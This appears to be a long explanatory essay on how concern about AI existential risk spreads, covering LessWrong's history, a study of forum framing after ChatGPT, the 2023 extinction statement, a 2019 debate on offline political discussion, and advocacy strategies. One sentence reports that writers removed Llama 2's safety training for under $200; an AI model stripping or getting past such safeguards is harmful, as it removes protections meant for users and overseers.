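# How opinion about AI risk spreads: in-person and online discussion compared

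## What it means for concern about AI risk to spread

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes very large harm. Some people who worry about it think mainly of misuse, such as a criminal using a chatbot to write malware. Others think of existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. They usually expect that danger to come from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. They also point to the difficulty of alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Burden and colleagues (2023) call the alignment problem unsolved in their history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.

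Many people who worry about AI risk want governments to act, but they disagree about where to make the case. Some prefer in-person conversation, while others prefer public argument online, private meetings with lawmakers, or appeals to a mass audience. A 2019 forum dispute was about whether political argument belonged online at all. Each preference rests on a guess about diffusion, the passage of an idea from person to person or from a source to an audience. Checking such a guess requires first deciding what is supposed to have spread.

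### Five stages

A person can hear of AI risk, believe in it, care enough to talk or vote accordingly, and act on it. After that, policy may or may not change. Advocates often quote a figure for one of these stages as though it were conclusive evidence about another.

Suppose Denise, who runs a pharmacy, gets a video from her nephew in which a computer scientist warns that AI could wipe out humanity. She has now heard of the risk, but she may think about it as little as she thinks about asteroid strikes. If she reads further and decides the scientist could well be right, she also believes in the risk. People who believe in it can still differ widely in how likely they think it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the probability of existential catastrophe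 from AI, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. A researcher who estimates 5% and one who estimates 60% might both say yes to a pollster who asks whether AI could end humanity.

Denise, at perhaps 10%, might never raise the subject. She tells the pollster that AI is dangerous but talks about drug prices when a candidate knocks on her door. The issue lacks salience for her, meaning that it has little weight in what she talks about and how she votes. If she starts talking about it to her sister or to customers, she may still not do anything a legislator would notice, such as calling a congressional office, giving money or joining a protest. If she and four hundred others in her district do call, their representative may back a bill that dies in committee. She can't control that last stage, which depends on timing, allies and drafting as well as on how many people are worried.

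People also skip stages. Someone who fears for her job can march against AI companies without believing that AI poses an extinction risk, and a lawmaker convinced by a single briefing from an advocate can propose an amendment that no constituent asked for. A video with a million views and a dinner after which two guests call their representative both achieve something, but at different stages, so we can't compare their effects by counting people.

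### In person or online, private or public

The places where people argue about AI risk differ along two axes: whether the participants share a room, and whether outsiders can listen.

| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **In person** | A dinner conversation | A town meeting |
| **Online** | A closed chat group | A video |

Campaigns can use both in-person and online discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which was similar to a town meeting and included a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. *Plz Don't Kill Us*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, describes a bootcamp at Lighthaven in Berkeley where short-video creators worked out how to bring existential risk to TikTok. The organizers of the bootcamp used an in-person gathering to produce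 material for public feeds.

When people contrast "offline" with "online" discussion, they tend to picture a dinner conversation and a video in a social media feed, which differ in more than whether people meet in person. Six people are at the dinner, while the video may reach six or six million. The dinner guests know one another, and a guest who doubts a claim can say so and get an answer, whereas most viewers of a video have no tie to the speaker and no prospect of a reply. After the dinner, the conversation lasts only in the guests' memories. The video stays up, and opponents, journalists and future employers can watch it too, which affects what a careful speaker will say.

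Group size, trust, interactivity, permanence and the range of possible listeners can all vary within the same medium. Few people in an audience of three hundred will speak at an in-person lecture. An online chat group of five old friends has most of the trust and exchange of a dinner conversation, although any member can copy and forward the messages. This variation makes experiments harder to interpret. If a doorstep conversation changes more minds than an advertisement in a social media feed, the reason may be that the canvasser listened and answered, which she could also have done on a video call.

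### Mailing lists, books and closed conferences

The idea that AI could be dangerous is older than the internet. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could keep it under control. Burden and colleagues describe most thinking on the subject before 2000 as speculative. A community that argued about it daily formed on mailing lists.

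Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, posted to a futurist mailing list called "extropians" before starting his own, SL4. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates SL4's first email to 6 February 2000 and the founding of his Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to July of that year. One subscriber recalls in *My recollection of how this all got started* that a main topic was whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a wide range of tasks, would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The subscriber was "eventually convinced" but reports that some others never were.

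According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky found his correspondents' reasoning so frustrating that he withdrew to do research alone. He later turned to teaching the thinking skills he believed the research required, first on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson launched in November 2006, and then on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of it. Meeting in person came later, at least for the subscriber, who moved to Berkeley, joined a group house and went to parties. When posting on LessWrong declined for a time, members built local meetups. The subscriber credits that period with making the community resilient, because members could no longer rely on the founder. This is the memory of one person who stayed, and those who read the same emails and drifted away have left no comparable account.

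In the 2010s, concern about AI risk gained institutions and famous supporters. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had once placed people who predicted runaway machine intelligence "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", as Burden and colleagues recount. In 2012 he co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, with AI as its main topic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists other events from those months: an article by Stephen Hawking, two fellow physicists and the computer scientist Stuart Russell; the creation of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit; an open letter in which AI experts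 called research on robust and beneficial AI important and timely; and a $10 million gift from Musk for such research. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the letter to 2015, the same year as an invitation-only conference in Puerto Rico.

Conversation was only one way the ideas spread. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) identify four mechanisms in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*: online community-building (through web forums and career advice), forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Career advice and prizes lead directly to the fourth stage because they guide or pay people to act.

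### What changed on LessWrong after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, letting anyone try the kind of system that forum members had been theorizing about. David Harket's *From Paperclips to Bombs* (2025) examines how the release affected their writing. Its final dataset contains 884 posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment", from a year before the release to a year after.

Harket first read a small sample closely and found two framings. In the "abstract" framing, the danger comes from the AI's own agency, as in Bostrom's thought experiment of a machine that converts the Earth into paperclips, and writers argue philosophically about what could happen. In the "tangible" framing, the danger comes from people misusing existing systems, and writers point to demonstrations. For example, one post reported that its writers had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for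 less than $200.

A program then sorted the whole set by comparing each post with 32 sample sentences for each framing. It computed two similarity scores, with 70% of the weight on the closest sentence and 30% on the average over all 32. Three people independently labelled 40 of the posts and settled their disagreements, and the program matched their final labels on 85% of the posts. Before settling disagreements, any two of the people had agreed on only about 80%, because many posts mixed the framings. Forty posts are too few to estimate the program's error rate precisely.

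By a simple count, the share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after. Because that count puts each mixed post in a single category, Harket also measured how far each post leaned to either side and dropped the posts that the program could not place with confidence, which left 55% of the data. The average lean still moved toward the tangible, by 0.41 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Harket calls this a medium-to-large effect, which is generous, since Cohen's usual convention treats 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. The shift for the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, on 14 March 2023 was 0.29, and it lost statistical significance under a stricter confidence filter.

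These figures compare the periods before and after each release with no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of new members or other news in the same months. GPT-4 came out only fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, so posts written after GPT-4 may also reflect the effect of ChatGPT. The direction of the change is still plausible. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports a similar pattern in articles about AI published in Sweden, where arguments about short-term risk rose markedly after ChatGPT and arguments about long-term risk rose more modestly, although most of the articles had no central argument about risk.

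Harket also concludes that the forum had not split into camps, since 94% of authors had written in both framings. That figure includes the posts the program classified with the least confidence. Among the most clear-cut posts, the overlap was 2.3%, though some drop is inevitable because filtering leaves fewer posts per author. The safer finding is that about six in ten posts were still abstract a year after ChatGPT's release. Nearly everyone in the sample was already at the third stage or beyond, so the study shows committed people changing their arguments, but not whether the new arguments persuaded anyone else.

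### The extinction statement and the campaigns after it

The best-known attempt to move the subject out of such circles was a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) in the *New York Times*. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organizers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader of Meta had signed.

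Before the text became public, organizers showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and from there it reached the AI companies, where some employees signed it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that it was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders, who had voiced their worries only in private. He thought even people in AI wrongly believed that only a handful of people were worried.

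The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives its aim as creating "common knowledge," which means that everyone knows a thing, knows that others know it, and so on. A hundred researchers may all be worried but stay silent because each thinks the others would find them foolish. A public list of names can remove that obstacle for all of them at once, while private conversations remove it two people at a time. The list can do this without persuading anyone of anything new about AI. The organizers wrote in the LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped to bring the risk further into the Overton window, the range of positions people can hold in public without seeming extreme.

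Hendrycks's 22-word statement won broad support but didn't commit its signatories to any action. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. It drew over 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading laboratories. Hendrycks didn't want a "menu of 30 potential interventions", and the statement named none, so a company could sign it and carry on as before. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament, where legislators heard it with the choice of remedy still open.

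Later efforts have aimed at larger audiences and asked for more. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title states its thesis. The Harvard event of March 2026 centred on the book. That same month protesters rallied outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* starts from the rally and argues that the field may not achieve its goals without broader support. By 10 November 2026 an issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* had reported in its headlines that the US midterm elections had favoured candidates who back AI regulation and that AI safety advocates were clashing over strategy.

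## Whether political argument should be kept offline

In December 2019 Wei Dai, who had been writing on LessWrong for at least ten years, proposed that the forum relax its norm against discussing concrete political issues. Members could write about politics in general terms, but many disliked posts about current controversies. Another post on the forum, *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, defends a version of this norm. It argues that even if a particular party is to blame for a problem, the community does better to discuss the problem without bringing party politics into it.

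In *Against Premature Abstraction of Political Issues*, Wei Dai objected that people who have to generalize too early will generalize badly, and that the norm of discussing politics in the abstract encouraged hidden agendas. Suppose a member is angry about one university's speech code and writes an essay on free inquiry that never mentions it. Readers can't check whether his principle fits the case he has in mind, or whether he picked the principle because it gives the answer he wanted. They may spend days attacking a weak argument that has little to do with why he holds his view, and the view could still be correct.

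Zack Davis, a software engineer who wrote for the forum, had faced that accusation a few months earlier. In his memoir *If Clarity Seems Like Death to Them*, he recalls another member complaining that he kept bringing in his "hobbyhorse", the classification of sex and gender, in an abstract form that left no room to discuss the actual question. *Politics is way too meta* makes the related complaint that political talk in general spends too little time on questions such as how much harm Hillary Clinton's insecure email server could have caused.

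Wei Dai wanted safeguards, and he was willing to restore the norm if the experiment went badly. He had already suggested showing political posts only to logged-in users with karma (a score based on other members' votes) above some threshold. One of his reasons for the experiment was specific to AI, as he thought people worried about existential risk would eventually have to deal with concrete politics and needed somewhere to practise.

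### Hubinger's case for talking in person

Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disagreed strongly. He wanted to discuss AI safety on LessWrong without readers connecting him to other people's political posts there. He worried about taint by association, in which a person or cause loses standing when others link them to a divisive quarrel or group. Wei Dai admitted that this was probably a dealbreaker for many people, "maybe even me". But he considered existential risk inherently political, and he expected a growing movement to come into conflict with other people's politics whether or not its members had prepared.

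Hubinger's preferred solution was "just taking political discussions offline". He acknowledged that this was harder for people who lived far from places like the San Francisco Bay Area, where many in the community lived. Wei Dai then asked how large an "efficiency hit" such a rule would involve, and how much progress would slow if people could discuss AI safety only in person, with no forums, journals, conferences or blogs.

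Hubinger said that losing online discussion would matter a good deal for academic subjects such as AI safety, "but not at all for politics". He thought that discussion aimed at persuading people or winning a debate is generally a bad way to find the truth, and that online discussion slips into it especially easily. Participants can sometimes avoid this by keeping the conversation academic and staying away from hot-button issues. He thought that was basically impossible in politics, so losing online political discussion might even improve the quality of political talk.

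This argument holds only if political debate is better at finding the truth in person than online, and Hubinger didn't compare the two. If debate is bad at finding the truth nearly everywhere, it is bad at dinner too. A fair test would give similar people the same political questions in groups of the same size, some in a room and some on a forum, and check their answers against known facts. Nobody in the thread cited such a test. Hubinger's impression of his own conversations can't replace one, because people choose their dinner guests, while a forum admits most people who want to join.

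The argument is also about working out what to believe. A campaigner who has already concluded that governments should regulate AI has to persuade people, so the objection that persuasion is a poor way to find the truth does not apply to her. She might still prefer to talk in person, but she would need a different reason.

Another commenter questioned whether a forum can keep politics out at all, since which issues are hot-button depends on time and place. Astronomy was political in Rome in 1632 but not in Berkeley in 2019. The commenter doubted that habits of discussion that would have failed in Rome on the question of whether the Earth moves could solve AI alignment in 2039. Someone replied that a simple rule of thumb against politics would steer people away from roughly the same topics as an elaborate theory of bad discussion, with less effort.

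The rule of thumb works as long as the political topics it excludes stay far from the forum's main subject. AI regulation moved close to that subject, and by 2026 it was an issue in the US midterm elections. Taken literally, Hubinger's rule would have moved discussion of AI policy offline just as governments began to work on it. He may not have meant that, but he did not say how to decide when a subject has become too political to post about.

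### What the 2009 debate can show

Wei Dai offered a counterexample. In 2009 some LessWrong members found comments on the forum offensive, while others denied that they were or couldn't see why anyone thought so. The quarrel, about gender, ran over several posts. Three other long-standing members tried to describe the general problem correctly before Wei Dai made his own attempt, and he doubted that this progress would have been possible if only a few people had been able to see the original dispute. He thought members learned how people give and take offence, and that this prevented later quarrels on the forum.

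Hubinger asked whether AI safety had benefited from the debate at all. He suspected that the debate had tied AI safety more closely to "political drama". Wei Dai agreed that it had at least been a distraction in the short run. He said it might also have tainted AI safety, although he had no personal knowledge of that.

The example is weak evidence for online discussion. Wei Dai was judging, ten years later, a debate he had helped to settle. He presumed that members were also discussing it in person at the time, so he could not say how much of the progress depended on the forum. Any later calm might also have come from the norm against politics that he wanted to relax. Still, Hubinger's reply didn't address the example's point. He had claimed that people can't reason well about politics online, and Wei Dai described a case where he believed they had. Hubinger responded by asking whether AI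 safety gained from the debate, which is a question about reputation. The participants could have learned something true even if the debate embarrassed their cause.

Wei Dai also questioned whether in-person conversations could spread political understanding widely enough to solve the political problems around AI, even if they were as productive as online ones. Hubinger did not answer this; his "not at all" was about the quality of discussion. Perhaps people reason better over dinner, but too few take part. How widely understanding would spread is also an empirical question. It depends on how much a conversation changes someone's mind and how far an idea spreads from one conversation to the next, and no one in the thread tried to estimate either.

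The reach a discussion needs depends on the task. Six people planning a meeting with a senator's staff can learn what they need from one another, but someone has to write down a mistake for several hundred advocates in different countries to avoid repeating it.

One commenter thought the choice was a false one, because people learn politics mainly by doing it, and suggested working for a party or a member of parliament, or helping in a national campaign. Wei Dai replied that he had joined places where he could do or observe politics, but that the people there lacked the background, in game theory for example, to analyse it with him. After watching politics, he needed help working out why things had happened and whether they would happen again.

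This small disagreement affects how much efficiency would be lost by keeping political argument offline. Hubinger accepted a large loss for AI safety, likely in part because researchers build on one another's written work. If political understanding accumulates in the same way, keeping it offline should also lose a good deal of efficiency. If it is mostly a skill learned through practice, a written record adds little. It is probably some of each. A volunteer learns to notice that a voter has stopped listening by knocking on doors, but she can also write down which argument failed with which committee, and someone in another city can use it.

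### The calculator that may never display 13

Davis published his reply to Hubinger as a separate post. He argued that people care about AI risk today because, around twenty years earlier, writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom followed an argument to a conclusion that serious academics would have called science fiction. If they had put their reputations first, he said, they would not have noticed the alignment problem. One commenter objected that they could have defended unpopular ideas only when those ideas were obviously important if true, as AI risk was. Davis conceded the point ("touché"). Another reply, apparently from Wei Dai, said Davis was attacking a straw man of Hubinger's position, since a person can treat taint as one drawback among many.

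Davis argued mainly by analogy. He imagined people so afraid of the number 13 that they want a calculator that does correct arithmetic but never displays a 13. The simplest way to make one is to build an ordinary calculator and add a rule that replaces 13 with something else. Engineers who don't yet understand arithmetic, and who feel intense pressure never to produce a 13, will probably fail to build either the ordinary calculator or the modified one. Davis argued that it is likewise easier to build a research community that reasons correctly than one that reasons correctly except that it never contradicts the Pope.

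A commenter answered that the extra rule adds little difficulty. Someone could build an ordinary calculator that shows an error message when the answer is 13, and people using it to find cosines would never see the message, because no cosine equals 13. Likewise, the commenter argued, AI researchers could reason about anything they liked and decline to discuss a few taboo subjects on LessWrong, most of which have little to do with AI. If one of those subjects turned out to matter for something very important, they could consult widely and then accept the damage from discussing that subject alone.

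Davis replied that 13 also turns up in the middle of calculations, so whether someone can finish a sum can depend on the order of the steps. Someone working out (6 + 7) + 1 gets stuck at 13, but working out 6 + (7 + 1) takes them through 8 to 14.

Whether this answers the commenter depends on whether one person does the calculation or several do. A person working alone can think of 13 without saying it and announce 14, so the ban doesn't hinder her. But if five people work in relay, and each can start only from the number the previous person displayed, the ban stops the relay when the first person has to display the sum of 6 and 7. Researchers who build on one another's published work are more like the relay, so Davis's argument is stronger for a field than for an individual. People talking in person can share the 13 with one another, but people elsewhere receive either the final answer without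 the working or nothing.

Davis's memoir records a similar argument from earlier in 2019 with Anna Salamon, the president of the Center for Applied Rationality, an organization close to MIRI. She had often recommended an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. She took it to mean that people should work out what they can't say in their culture and then not say it, to avoid pointless conflicts. Davis thought she was unusually good at thinking things without saying them. He believed that most people under such restrictions get worse at thinking, and that the damage grows with group size. Steven Kaas, another long-time member, told him to consider whether the problem could be solved. Kaas said that gravity hinders NASA, but NASA shouldn't spend effort trying to reduce it. Davis agreed that he needed to address whether the problem was solvable. His own claim about groups is also empirical,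 and he supported it with episodes from one community in which he was an aggrieved party.

The analogy also assumes that taboo subjects are connected to useful ones, as numbers are to each other in arithmetic, but the strength of that connection varies. Someone can study how a neural network stores facts without taking a view on gender. Another commenter pointed out that building AI to satisfy human preferences requires a theory of human preferences, and that some of the information that might inform such a theory is taboo. Predicting how governments will behave as AI advances also requires a theory of politics.

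### Permalinks and private rooms

Davis was happy to move political argument to a separate forum, such as TheMotte, a Reddit community that already hosted it, but he objected to taking it offline. He found that "extremely onerous", citing a principle he called "Permalink or It Didn't Happen". A permalink is a lasting web address for one post or comment. Davis accepted that a conversation without one exists, but doubted that it exists in a way that matters. When a commenter mentioned academics who avoid taboo topics in public and get everything right in private, Davis replied that this helps only the people they talk to.

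His slogan overstates the case, because a conversation that leaves no record can still lead someone to change jobs or draft a bill. A permalink lets strangers find an argument years later and correct it, and the person who made the argument does not have to repeat it to each newcomer.

In a different LessWrong thread, Davis argued more broadly that "private deliberation is extremely dependent on public information". He was replying to someone who wanted private spaces for deciding which policies to support. That person said that in public, others treat every argument as a weapon, and onlookers reduce a careful view to one sentence before passing it on. Davis replied that when friends meet to choose a policy, they rely mostly on what they have read or heard rather than what they have checked themselves. If every writer they rely on has left out whatever might sound bad, they will start with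 a distorted picture, however frank they are with one another.

One participant gave an example about AI that helped Davis's case, perhaps unintentionally. He believed that the prospect of advanced AI makes stopping global warming less valuable. But he was willing never to say so, because many listeners would respond by dismissing advanced AI, and he cared more that they be right about AI. Each such omission can be sensible on its own, but readers who see only the remaining arguments can't tell that one is missing.

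Davis's memoir contains a sharper case, which he heard from a friend. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had written publicly that he was "excited to see OpenAI joining the space". According to the friend, Soares explained in private that "excited" wasn't necessarily positive and here meant something closer to "terrified". Davis recognized that most adults would see this as the ordinary language of press releases. The story is also second-hand, and Davis was building a case against MIRI. If the story is accurate, though, people who knew Soares learned what a leading figure in AI safety thought of a major new laboratory, while his public statement would have given other readers the opposite impression.

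Another participant argued that most of the harm comes from readers who treat filtered public discussion as complete, and that the remedy is to teach them otherwise. Davis granted that a sufficiently clever reader could correct for censorship. But the reader would need some idea of what is missing. Someone who knew that announcements tend to be cheerful might have discounted "excited" to "indifferent", but would have been very unlikely to guess "terrified". Davis also asked what happens when people need common knowledge, which private corrections can't supply. People can pursue common knowledge without arguing in public, however, as the organizers of the 2023 extinction statement did when they gathered signatures privately and then published the list.

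Private talk depends most on a forum's public writing when the forum is a main source on the subject. People would still argue about abortion in newspapers and journals if LessWrong never mentioned it. A commenter similarly said that the LessWrong community would not have been more wrong about any major issue if nobody had posted on TheMotte. In 2019, few other places covered the politics of advanced AI in any detail, so silence about it on LessWrong would have left a larger gap.

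### Who pays for the taint

The thread offers some anecdotal support for Hubinger's concern about reputation. One commenter had stopped mentioning LessWrong in real life because of its political baggage. The commenter had no particular problem with the debates but thought they gave outsiders too much to quote selectively. Political posts can therefore harm the reputation of people on the site who never wrote one.

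The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a more serious case in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. An alignment organization withdrew a job offer after he sent it a curriculum with some controversial material. He later learned that one of the people involved was more concerned about his tweets than about the curriculum. Ngo had the impression that this person hoped to recruit academics who were new to alignment and feared that they might stay away. This is one side's account, and it shows that an employer feared association with him might hurt it, but not whether any academic would have refused to join. A survey of potential recruits could help answer that.

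Talking in person reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In the discussion of Davis's post, someone proposed that people sit in a room, turn off their recording devices and agree not to repeat outside what was said. Another commenter had done this once, and the organizer who set the rule later repeated in public what people had said. Online discussion can also be made harder to trace. Participants suggested chats with random nicknames and no written record, and a separate site with usernames that nobody could easily link to LessWrong accounts. These arrangements differ in who can learn from the discussion and who might be harmed by it.

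| Arrangement | Who can read or recall it later | Who risks taint |
|---|---|---|
| Open threads on LessWrong | Anyone | All members, including those who took no part |
| Threads for approved members only | Approved members | All members, if someone shares a screenshot |
| A separate site with unlinked usernames | Anyone | Participants, if someone identifies them |
| Conversation in person | Those present | Those present, if someone talks |

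The separate site keeps most of the benefits Davis saw in a permanent record and avoids much of what Hubinger feared. It does little for an advocate whose argument depends on her name and credentials, such as a scientist writing to a legislator. Davis wanted people to notice that avoiding taint made their work harder and to look for workarounds, such as pseudonyms or agreements to defend one another. He said he was not asking LessWrong to ignore taint.

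Silence can also affect a reputation. One participant observed that people may take a refusal to debate an issue as agreement with the majority. *EAs shouldn't talk about most politics* advises effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to stay out of most political subjects. A commenter who mostly agreed worried that this would prevent effective altruists from becoming known as politically diverse and well informed about both sides, which the commenter thought harder to achieve but more valuable. Hubinger agreed with a suggestion that people talk loudly and publicly about racism and sexism, where the subject allows it. His rule was therefore aimed at open-ended debate and left room for public statements. How much candour to give up for a better reputation is partly a question of values, so measuring candour and reputation would not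 settle it.

Hubinger replied to Davis only once. He said he did not believe that people should assume their current work is the most important thing and protect it no matter what. He wrote that thinking hard about what matters most was "incredibly valuable", and that where hot-button issues bore on it, people should discuss them offline, where the conversation could be better and "nobody ends up tainted by other people's beliefs by association". He added that he probably wouldn't answer further comments, because he didn't think such conversations worked online. As a result, the online record of the dispute sets out Davis's side at much greater length than Hubinger's.

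## Whom to persuade first: lawmakers, the wider public or people worried about present harms

Campaigners who already want governments to restrain AI have to decide whom to talk to first. Some start with lawmakers, some with the general public, and some with people who worry about what AI is doing to their jobs or their children. Others think a mass campaign of any kind would do harm. The choice of audience affects the choice of channel. A dozen staff can meet a few hundred lawmakers in person, but they can reach several million voters only through newspapers, broadcasts, advertisements or social media.

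### Telling lawmakers plainly

Preventing superintelligence would require governments to spend money, use diplomatic leverage and give the issue years of attention. ControlAI (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, holds that only governments with a deep understanding of the danger will do this, and that most decision-makers have barely heard of it. The group calls this the awareness gap. It proposes to meet every relevant lawmaker, describe the risk of extinction "without mincing words", ask for a specific action, and then ask again. It expects informed governments with public support to pass national bans. A coalition of countries would then enforce an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with inspections and sanctions. To involve the public, ControlAI also gives constituents tools for writing to their representatives.

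Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, divides the work into four steps in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026): getting attention, giving information, persuading people to care, and getting them to act. He calls persuasion "literally the easiest step", since lawmakers already want themselves and everyone else to stay alive. He thinks other organizations treat it as the hard step, so they protect their respectability and avoid mentioning extinction. He says experts warned ControlAI that it could not raise extinction with politicians, but more than 110 UK lawmakers have since backed its campaign.

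One commenter replied that some political actions are real and others are fake. The commenter argued that information may be enough to get lawmakers to sign a vague statement, but that they have to accept the worldview behind a law if it stops companies from making a great deal of money. Alfour answered that he wants a series of public acts, each harder and more important than the last. The plan is sensible, but it doesn't show that the earlier acts will lead to the later ones.

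ControlAI's theory fails if lawmakers can understand the risk and still refuse to act against their own interests to reduce it. In that case, another hundred briefings might produce another fifty signatures but no law. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that also briefs officials, counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and roughly three who push for safety even when it disadvantages them. The gap suggests that lack of awareness is not the only obstacle. It may also reflect timing, because the number who had spoken was doubling about every five and a half months, so many had only recently begun.

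The same writer estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. As evidence that the subject is rarely raised, the writer notes that of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned "takeover". But the writer also describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organizations, most of which had signed a call for red lines on AI. It named no risks because the organizations feared that officials would stop reading. Since people may leave out these risks from either ignorance or tact, we can't measure the awareness gap by counting mentions.

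### Too many researchers for each advocate

If the obstacle is that officials haven't heard the case, the field needs people to make it. In 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued that the field had hired the wrong mix of researchers and advocates. Its director went through public websites and LinkedIn profiles and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on US AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He classified people largely by job title and kept the list private, so an outsider would have to repeat the work to check it. He left out his own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs for lack of funding.

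He thinks governance research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so it does little good when there are few advocates. In the same way, a surveyor is worth hiring if a thousand carpenters will build on the plots she marks out, but if only two people want to build houses, both should work as carpenters.

A simple model can test the argument on its own terms. Suppose influence equals A × R^b, where A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers, and b measures how much research improves each advocate's work. For a fixed total staff, influence is greatest when R/A equals b. A ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate is therefore right only if b is 3.6. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make each advocate about twelve times as effective, which hardly anyone would claim.

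The model leaves out research that helps without an advocate, such as a safety method that a company adopts on its own. It also assumes that the fiftieth advocate to visit Congress gets as good a hearing as the fifth. Above all, the argument fails if nobody yet knows which laws would help, because more advocates would then spread bad advice faster. The head of CeSIA answers that governments aren't applying even the measures experts already recommend. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, could make it harder to build a dangerous virus. The US government's AI Action Plan mentioned screening, but the law still did not require it.

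### The general public

The Center for AI Policy wanted more people to talk to officials, but *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, recommends talking to nearly everyone else. It uses a distinction from public opinion research between persuasion, which changes what someone believes, and framing, which changes how much weight they give to beliefs they already hold. Persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject and on the first attempt, because a failed attempt leaves the listener better informed and harder to persuade.

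The writer therefore saw almost no value in continuing to persuade machine learning researchers, US officials and heavy users of social media, because those among them who were going to accept the arguments had already done so. Most other people had not heard the arguments, and many thought of AI as a chatbot that programmers had written line by line and fully understood. The writer suggested reaching them through comedians, newspapers and podcasts with broad audiences, and perhaps through a 2028 presidential candidate who would run only to make the other candidates discuss the subject.

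The writer opposed small protests because they might give the public a first impression of "those crazy fringe protestors". An organizer replied that small protests are the only way to get big ones. Another commenter had taken part in German protests that were large almost from the start, but a third pointed out that one of them drew on a long local history of environmental campaigning. Nobody produced data on whether small protests put people off. If first impressions matter as much as the writer thinks, a comedian's bad joke about killer robots could also do damage.

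Another commenter wrote that many employees have a boss who makes them use AI tools that don't work and then blames them for the results. Their dislike of AI helps a campaigner, the commenter argued, but a campaigner who tells them that AI is improving fast sounds like their boss.

The case for turning to the public first depends on informed people having already made up their minds. A commenter disputed this at the time, saying that machine learning researchers in particular constantly revise their views. The number of members of Congress who discuss loss of control rose from a handful in early 2023 to 40 by July 2026, which also counts against the premise. But some of them may have spoken up because voters were becoming worried, which would support the writer's advice to start with the public even if informed people had not made up their minds.

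### Starting with jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise against opening with extinction when addressing the public. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives. They took these ideas from psychological research on other subjects and acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the same mechanisms apply to AI risk.

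Their organization, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But 60% worried about AI's effects on relationships and 57% about its effects on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank, later worked with Seismic on a survey in Sweden and found that people there were even more likely to expect AI to worsen unemployment than people in the five earlier countries.

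In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest on average and those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about children also did well and varied least.

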